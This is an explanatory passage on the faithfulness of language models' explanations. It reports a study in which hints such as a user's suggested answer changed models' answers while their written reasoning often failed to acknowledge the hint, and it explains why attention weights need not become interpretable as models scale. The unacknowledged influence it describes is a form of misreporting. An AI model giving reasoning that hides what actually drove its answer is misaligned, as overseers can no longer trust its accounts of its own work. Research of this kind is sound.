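*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that model family and training method predict faithfulness better than parameter count. The study gave 12 open reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Half of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which weakens any comparison by parameter count. The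 rates also depend on the grader, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues used everyday questions, for which a capable model usually has good reasons for its answer, so a sensible explanation is also likely to be true. They warn that this need not hold when the real reason would look bad. Hints create such cases, because the real reason is that the model followed a hint. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

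### Why better explanations in words need not mean better attention highlights

A written explanation is part of the model's output, so training affects it directly. Models learn to write explanations from human examples, and further training often rewards answers that people find clear and convincing. A more capable model is also better at following the request, keeping track of an inserted word and describing how it tends to answer. Written explanations therefore have several ways to improve as models become more capable, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because people can reward only what looks right to them.

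Ordinary training changes attention weights only through their effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can give the same output, and in those cases training does not determine which token an attention-based explanation highlights. A larger model can therefore predict text better while its weights become no easier to interpret, or while more of its attention goes to a sink token.

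Attention weights can still become more informative as a by-product of training. For example, training favours retrieval heads because they improve the output. But it does not require the other heads to have readable weights, or an average over all heads to rank words by their effect on the output. Learned attention attribution adds that requirement only after training and does not change the attention weights.
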